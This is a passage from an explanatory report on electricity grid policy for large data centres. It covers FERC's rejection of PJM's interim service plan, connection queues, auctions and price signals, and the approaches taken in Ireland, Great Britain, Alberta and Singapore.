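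The order of the cuts is harder to defend, because PJM would have cut new data centres before calling on customers it already pays to reduce demand. If a factory in that programme loses $600 for each megawatt-hour it gives up and a data centre loses $2,500, cutting the data centre first wastes $1,900 per megawatt-hour. The order does protect existing customers, and state legislators had pressed for it, according to the industry group Advanced Energy United. PJM also proposed to pay data centres for the cuts, at up to half the penalty rate for suppliers that fail to deliver, but the payment wouldn't change which customers were cut first.

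FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, including the interim service and the rules on new capacity. It said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, Howland reports. FERC kept two small parts, according to *Strike Two* (2026) in the trade publication Marcellus Drilling News.

The table compares the rejected plan with the conditional service that FERC had approved for SPP four months earlier.

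| | SPP's conditional service | PJM's interim service |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use it | Customers that request it for a large load | New large loads without enough new supply |
| What the operator can cut | The part of the load on this service | The part without matching supply |
| How long it lasts | Up to seven years | Until the load has supply of its own or a share of the backstop |
| FERC's decision | Accepted | Rejected |

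SPP sells a transmission service to customers that ask for it, which is clearly within federal authority. PJM would have imposed a condition on a group of retail customers and directed utilities to cut their power first. This difference probably explains much of the state-authority problem, although PJM left the choice of individual sites to states and utilities.

The law allows different treatment when there is a good reason for it, so a separate category for large loads isn't discriminatory in itself. SPP justified its extra requirements on the grounds that large loads can disturb the grid. PJM justified its plan mainly by a shortage of supply, but a megawatt of existing demand contributes as much to a shortage as a megawatt of new demand. Under the plan, two identical data centres could also have faced different terms because one opened in May 2027 and the other in July.

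The decision largely leaves emergency cuts to data centres to the states (SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026)). PJM's June draft had relied more heavily on the states, offering data they could use to set their own retail rules (PJM's *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026)). But each state has a weak incentive to act. If Virginia required its data centres to stop in a shortage, customers in all 13 states would share the benefit, but only Virginia would risk losing investment to its neighbours.

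### The November filings

Five grid operators submitted their answers to the June orders on November 16. Their plans differed markedly (Patel (2026), *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. Others concentrated on flexible loads, rules for bringing capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has to approve the changes before they take effect.

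Studying a data centre and a power plant together could reveal savings that separate studies miss. If a 500 MW data centre and a neighbouring 500 MW plant apply separately, engineers may design one line to bring power in and another to take it out, when neither is necessary. The saving depends on both opening. If the plant is late, the data centre still needs its line or has to accept interruptions.

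PJM's proposal would also keep processing requests in groups and wouldn't sell the earliest connections to those who value them most. Missing a group can delay a project considerably. The nuclear company Oklo said that its 750 MW project in Virginia would be delayed by at least 18 months if it missed PJM's current study cycle, and FERC refused to reinstate the project (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

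### Should data centres wait for supply?

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants large loads to wait in a queue until enough power plants and lines are ready to serve them, or to bring their own supply. In November 2025 it filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse loads it couldn't serve reliably. PJM replied that the complaint was an attempt to narrow its options while it was still discussing them with members. FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider's *FERC denies IMM complaint*.

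The monitor argues that connecting a data centre puts other customers at risk, because once the data centre is running, a shortage of supply can black them out. The data centre may not keep a promise to cut demand, and even if it does, it still raises energy prices during the rest of the year. Refusing to connect it avoids these problems, and nobody has to predict how it will behave in an emergency.

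Waiting for a connection is also expensive. By the earlier estimate, an AI data centre loses as much by waiting a year as it would by stopping for 44 hours a year over 20 years. The grid would have had power to spare in most hours of the year spent waiting.

The comparison assumes that the data centre shuts down when told to. If a 1,000 MW site kept running through a ten-hour shortage and the operator had to cut off the same amount of power to homes, the loss at $20,000/MWh would be $200 million. SPP's requirement for remote disconnection addresses this risk well, because the operator doesn't have to rely on the owner's cooperation. The monitor's position is much stronger for a data centre that can't stop and has no backup.

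### Selling access

Regulators could charge for access instead of making applicants wait, and set the charge at the marginal cost of plants and lines. On Buckeye's figures, transmission adds about $100,000 per MW each year, and capacity costs $118,625 at PJM's latest price. Together these come to roughly a tenth of the $2.2 million annual profit assumed for a megawatt of AI computing. The charge would make data centres cover more of their costs and would deter weak projects, but most AI companies would pay it and stay in the queue.

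An auction would raise the price until demand matched the available capacity. In the example with the chemical works, the AI company would win the early place and, if winners paid the highest losing bid, would pay $300 million. That sum is also the place's short-run marginal cost, because the chemical works gives up that much by waiting. The two methods differ only while capacity is scarce. If auction prices stay above the cost of an upgrade, the network should expand until they fall to that cost, as in Boiteux's rule for power plants.

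As with the open season for transmission capacity described earlier, the auction proceeds should go to other customers, and winners should not be able to leave their capacity unused. Capacity at Houston is no substitute for capacity at Childress, so each auction might attract only a few bidders, who could keep the price low.

Applicants could also compete by offering to accept more interruptions. An operator might offer the next 500 MW to the data centre willing to go without grid power for the most hours a year. This would favour sites with batteries or work that can wait, and would require less new capacity. SPP's conditional service is a simple version with fixed terms.

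### Should prices do the work instead?

Some economists attribute special rules for data centres to regulators suppressing prices. Lynne Kiesling argues that price caps and flat rates weaken the response to shortages, while Ferraro wants large users to pay real-time prices or sharp charges at peak times. If prices could rise to the value of lost power and every large customer paid them, an old smelter and a new data centre would have the same reason to stop drawing power. Regulators wouldn't need to decide which industry deserved power, and a data centre that wanted protection from high prices could sign a contract with a power plant.

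This argument is right about efficiency, and it identifies the main weakness of PJM's rejected plan, which sorted customers by when they arrived instead of by the value of their use. But it requires prices that PJM doesn't have. A site that loses $2,500 of computing per megawatt-hour won't stop for a price of $2,000, and governors have already intervened to cap capacity prices. Until prices can rise far enough, a contract that lets the operator disconnect a data centre can partly substitute for them. Operators could avoid singling out one class of customer by offering that contract to any large customer, with the same faster connection in return.

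### Does bringing supply add any?

A data centre that brings its own supply helps other customers only if that supply adds to the region's total. Suppose a nuclear plant that sells 1,000 MW to the region contracts to sell it all to a data centre next door instead. The region's other customers then have 1,000 MW less. Under the December order, the owner of an existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until the necessary transmission upgrades are in service, and has to pay for them (JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*). This protects the network from overloads but doesn't replace the lost generation.

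PJM's rejected rules were meant to exclude such cases by requiring capacity that was "new and not repackaged", POWER Magazine reports. Even a new plant may add little if it uses a turbine that another developer would have bought. The three main manufacturers have a combined backlog of 220 GW. If an AI company outbids a utility in Georgia for a 500 MW turbine due in 2030, PJM gains 500 MW and Georgia loses it. If it outbids another developer in PJM, PJM gains nothing, even though the data centre would have met the rule.

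Competition for turbines is severe. The first group of projects in PJM's new study process includes 99.8 GW of gas capacity. Turbine backlogs led the developer Advanced Power to seek a waiver to change a $2 billion gas project in PJM's fast-track review (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). FERC refused because a waiver could harm other developers (Howland, 2026, *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*).

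Connections for power plants are scarce too. In June, FERC approved another fast track in PJM for plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years. The track accepts only ten requests a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). If more than ten qualify in a year, a plant backed by an AI company could take the place of one that would have served everyone.

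Diversion should matter less over time. A 15-year contract with a wealthy company gives a plant's investors steady income, which PJM's one-year capacity price doesn't provide, and more orders give turbine manufacturers a reason to expand. For the next few years, batteries, upgrades to existing plants and payments to other customers to use less are more likely to add to total capacity, because they mostly don't need new large turbines. PJM's first study group includes 60 GW of storage. A contract that keeps an old plant open can also help, but only if the plant would otherwise have closed, which is hard to prove.

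The amount of supply matters as much as its origin. Under PJM's regional formula, a 500 MW data centre requires about 470 MW of accredited capacity, which takes 600 MW of installed capacity at the average rate of credit. A data centre that brought 500 MW of average plants would fall nearly 80 MW short of the accredited capacity it needs. The same amount of solar would leave a larger gap, because PJM's worst shortages increasingly come in winter, often after dark.

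States could now write their own definitions of new supply. Advanced Energy United reports that many advocates want a regional standard because states might credit resources that add little to reliability as PJM measures it. If a state gave a solar farm full credit, a data centre relying on it could count as fully supplied while the region was still short of power on a January evening.

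## How do countries outside the United States handle the same demand?

Ireland and the Canadian province of Alberta have gone further than PJM by making new supply a condition of connecting a large data centre. Great Britain connects data centres from a queue, and Singapore divides a fixed amount of capacity among the applicants its government prefers. None of the four relies mainly on price to decide who gets power.

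### Ireland: an obligation to bring supply

Data centres' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). The world share is about 1.5%. GridBeyond's *CRU firms up new data centre requirements* reports that total Irish demand grew 30% over ten years, so data centres account for most of the growth.

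In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to apply strict criteria to data centres and offer them connections only if the power system could accommodate them. The CRU said it didn't want a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry says the policy amounts to one in practice. The policy mattered most around Dublin, where most of the data centres are.

A limit on new connections can take a decade to noticeably affect consumption. In Ireland, data centres kept using more electricity after such a limit because sites with existing contracts went on adding servers. The grid operator EirGrid forecasts that contracts already signed will raise data centres' consumption from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand.

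The CRU replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. The new policy covers only data centres and applies to new applications, as Arthur Cox (2025), another law firm, explains. The main obligations fall on sites above 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW), according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

Such a site must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the maximum power it can draw. The plant has to sell into the wholesale market, so it serves the whole system instead of standing idle as a backup. GridBeyond reports that the plant's capacity, after an allowance for breakdowns, has to match the connection throughout, and that the data centre can't start up or expand until the supply is in place. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) adds that the plant can't have a limit on its running hours, which would exclude most diesel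 backup. In return, the site has no separate duty to cut its demand.

This is easier to enforce than a promise to switch off in an emergency, because the operator only has to withhold power from a site that isn't yet running. AI companies can also afford it. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a 100 MW plant financed over 20 years at 8% costs about $20 million a year, roughly 1% of what the site's chips would rent for.

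Gas supply may constrain data centres more than cost does. The CRU has warned that new data centres and power plants could strain the gas network, and has proposed that new industrial customers accept interruptible gas supply until the network is stronger. Gas plants that sell into the electricity market would be exempt, so the plants that data centres build could keep running while other new gas users were cut off.

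The second obligation is to match at least 80% of yearly demand with power from new renewable projects in Ireland that have had no state subsidy. For a steady 100 MW site this means about 700,000 MWh a year, or some 270 MW of wind turbines if they average 30% of their capacity. Developers have six years to get the projects running. The match is only yearly, as with the certificates described earlier. This obligation is harder to enforce than the first, since after six years the operator would have to restrict a working data centre.

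It is too early to judge the results. Grid operators had until the end of March 2026 to publish the application process, and a data centre takes two or three years to build.

### Great Britain: a cheap place in a long queue

The queue of British customers with contracts to connect to the grid grew from 41 GW of future demand in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, compared with the country's peak demand of 45 GW. The energy regulator Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) first put the number of data centres in this queue at about 140, totalling 50 GW. By July, Ofgem's *Curate* (2026) had raised the count to about 315 data centres and 73 GW. Only about 2 GW is connected so far, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (2026), from the trade newsletter Anthony at GridteamAI. Some projects wait up to eight years, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand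 connections reforms* (2026).

Britain's rules encouraged speculative applications for grid connections. When Britain reformed its connection queue, a power plant had to show that it was both ready and needed, but a new customer only had to be ready. A place in the queue costs little to hold and greatly increases the value of the land, so a developer can hold several places and profit by selling one. At least 9 GW of projects that had applied as batteries switched to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025.

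Removing speculators won't be enough, though. In the first count, the developers of 71 data centres totalling about 20 GW said they had already made a final investment decision. If all 71 were built and ran at full power, they would add more than 40% to the country's peak demand.

Ofgem proposes a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for data centres above 40 MW, which is 2.5% to 7.5% of the average construction cost. The developer would get it back when the site connects and lose it if the project ends before then. The table shows a developer's expected loss on a 100 MW project, depending on how likely the project is to be built.

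| Chance that the site is built | Expected loss at the lowest fee | Expected loss at the highest fee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | £2.4 million | £7.1 million |
| 50% | £11.9 million | £35.6 million |
| 10% | £21.4 million | £64.1 million |

The fee costs a speculator nine times as much as a serious developer, apart from the cost of tying up the money. But a developer who has paid loses the deposit by leaving, which is a reason to hold on to a failing project. Ofgem considered a deposit that grows over time, which would make developers reconsider more often, but preferred a single payment, which it judged a stronger deterrent and simpler to run. It would also set deadlines for showing that they have a credible customer, finance and orders for electrical equipment. Developers who missed them could lose their place.

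Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026. Separately, the UK government has consulted on letting projects it considers strategic connect sooner. That could help a valuable project queued behind a weak one, but officials would have to judge that value without bids.

### Why Britain kept a single wholesale price

Great Britain has a single national wholesale price in each half-hour, whereas PJM and ERCOT have locational marginal prices. When Scottish wind farms produce more than the lines to the south can carry, the system operator pays some of them to stop and gas plants in the south to run, and customers across the country share the cost.

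Suppose that for 2,000 hours a year an extra megawatt-hour costs £10 to supply in the north and £90 in the south, while everyone pays £70. Over those hours, a steady 100 MW data centre costs the system £16 million more in the south than in the north. Its energy bill is the same in both places, so the bill gives the developer no reason to choose the north.

Zonal pricing would have divided the country into regions, each with its own electricity price. In 2025 the government instead chose what it calls reformed national pricing, as GridBeyond notes. Ministers argued that zones would take years to introduce and would make investors in wind and solar farms less sure of their income, just when the country needed them to build. They also thought it unfair for customers to pay more because of where they lived.

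The concern about investors is serious, because a higher cost of finance could cancel much of the saving. The fairness argument applies to households but hardly to a new data centre, which can choose its location. The government could in principle have kept a national price for households and charged new large sites a local price.

It is doubtful that many AI companies would have moved. The £16 million in the example is about 1% of what the site's chips would rent for. PJM has had local prices for years, yet the world's largest cluster of data centres grew up in Northern Virginia, one of the more expensive places to supply. An earlier connection date in the north would probably attract more AI companies. The reformed system is meant to give stronger signals about location, and CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) discusses what these might mean for large users.

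### Alberta: a cap, then an obligation

By June 2025, large customers had asked to connect more than 16 GW to Alberta's grid, whose peak demand was just over 12 GW (AESO, 2025). AESO, the province's grid operator, set a temporary limit of 1,200 MW on these connections, the most it thought the grid could serve reliably on cautious assumptions about available power plants. Two projects received all of it, one 970 MW and the other 230 MW (AESO, *Large Load Projects*).

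A quota this scarce is valuable to its holder. The consultancy blog Reynar IT (2026) reports second-hand that one allocation was resold for C$18 million. If so, the market priced access, but the money went to the first holder rather than to other electricity customers.

In June 2026 Alberta moved to a bring-your-own-generation obligation for data centres that draw 75 MW or more from the transmission grid (Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues, 2026, *Alberta's BYOG Framework*). A developer who pairs a site with new generation or storage, or with spare capacity at an existing plant, gets priority over one who doesn't. The supply must at least equal the site's maximum demand but can be anywhere on the grid.

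Normally the plant has to connect first, but once it has regulatory approval, the data centre can draw on a pool of temporary grid power for up to three years. AESO has proposed limiting that pool to 1,600 MW. When supply is short, sites using the pool must cut their demand before anyone else. In a more severe shortage, all large data centres, even those whose own plants are running, must cut their demand before other customers. This order of cuts resembles the one in the PJM plan that FERC rejected, and has the same drawback.

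The pool also raises demand before the new supply exists. Macpherson's *Temporary Grid Power for Data Centres Will Raise Electricity Bills* reports that the pool equals about 13% of Alberta's peak demand, and that AESO has acknowledged the pool will raise electricity bills.

The regulation allows any kind of generation, but AESO proposed to accept only gas at first. Potkins (2026), in *Alberta to free up a huge amount of power*, reports that each plant would have to be able to run its data centre even if both were cut off from the grid. This requirement is stricter than a connected site needs. *Bring Your Own Generation* (2026), by the Pembina Institute, an environmental think tank, supports the obligation but objects to limiting it to gas. The restriction was still a proposal in October, according to Weisberg (2026), in *Power proposal for data centres limited to natural gas*.

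One large gas plant, the 1.8 GW Greenlight project, is already going ahead. Regulators approved it in June, and Meta confirmed that it would build a 1 GW data centre to use the power. That is encouraging, but Greenlight also held one of the two places under the original cap, so its progress is only weak evidence that the new rules work.

Developers have meanwhile looked for ways around the rules. AESO noticed more applications just below 75 MW and can now treat neighbouring sites as one. On December 2, 2026, it said it would extend the obligation to data centres on local networks, with rules due in January 2027, according to Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids* (2026).

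Alberta's queue has kept growing too. *Alberta data centres, tracked* (2026), a small independent tracker from FlossyPurse Studios, counted 26.8 GW of requests in October. In September 2025 AESO had judged only 4.8 GW of 20.7 GW viable. The proposed fee for a data centre is C$15,000 per MW, refundable once the developer signs a contract. That is a small fraction of even the lowest British deposit, so it probably won't discourage many developers.

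### Singapore: a quota awarded on merit

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*. It has since released capacity in competitive rounds, starting with a pilot of 80 MW. The second round opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW.

Singapore chose among data centre proposals without asking applicants to bid money. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), from the government's economic development agency, lists the criteria as each proposal's strategic value, its investment and research in Singapore, and its environmental performance. At least half of a site's power had to come from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into walls. Cooling and other overheads could add no more than 25% to the energy used by the computers.

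Singapore's government received more than 20 data centre proposals. In August 2026 it provisionally gave four companies 50 MW each, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). One large AI campus could use the entire 200 MW. The government will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

At the profit assumed earlier for AI computing, $2.2 million per MW each year, a 50 MW allocation is worth about $110 million a year. An auction would have collected part of that in cash and shown which applicant valued the capacity most. Singapore instead takes its share as research, investment and cleaner fuel, which may be worth more to the country than the cash, but without bids nobody can tell. The equal split also suggests that officials weren't trying to match each allocation to what the winner could do with it.

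### When a quota is better than a price

A regulator that sets a charge can't be sure how much demand will follow, while a quota fixes the demand but leaves the value of the capacity unknown. In 2025, Alberta's grid operator, AESO, couldn't tell whether 5 GW or 20 GW of requests were real, and the grid had room for only 1.2 GW. A charge set slightly too low could have let in several gigawatts too many. A firm limit was safer because blackouts become very expensive once spare capacity runs out.

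The case for a quota weakens once companies have time to build. Extra demand then mostly leads to new plants and lines, and regulators can estimate their cost and charge for it. Keeping the quota after that turns away data centres that would pay for their own supply. Alberta's move from a cap to an obligation to build is consistent with this logic, but the obligation fixes how much each site must build even where paying another customer to use less electricity would be cheaper.

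### Differences between the grids

Queue sizes are a poor guide to which system works best, because Britain's 125 GW counts signed connection contracts, while Alberta's 26.8 GW counts requests. Spare capacity also depends on the connection point, as Mughees and colleagues note, so a limit that suits one grid may not suit another.

Local conditions also affect what each rule costs. Alberta produces a lot of natural gas, so a requirement to build gas plants is cheaper to meet there than in Ireland, where the gas network is under strain. Singapore has little land for wind or solar farms, so it asks for imported fuels and solar panels on buildings. A company that gets no share of Singapore's quota can build across the strait in Malaysia, so the quota may move demand to another grid without reducing it.

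Ireland, Alberta and Singapore also each have one government that sets the connection rules and answers to the customers who bear the cost of a shortage, whereas PJM has no such government.
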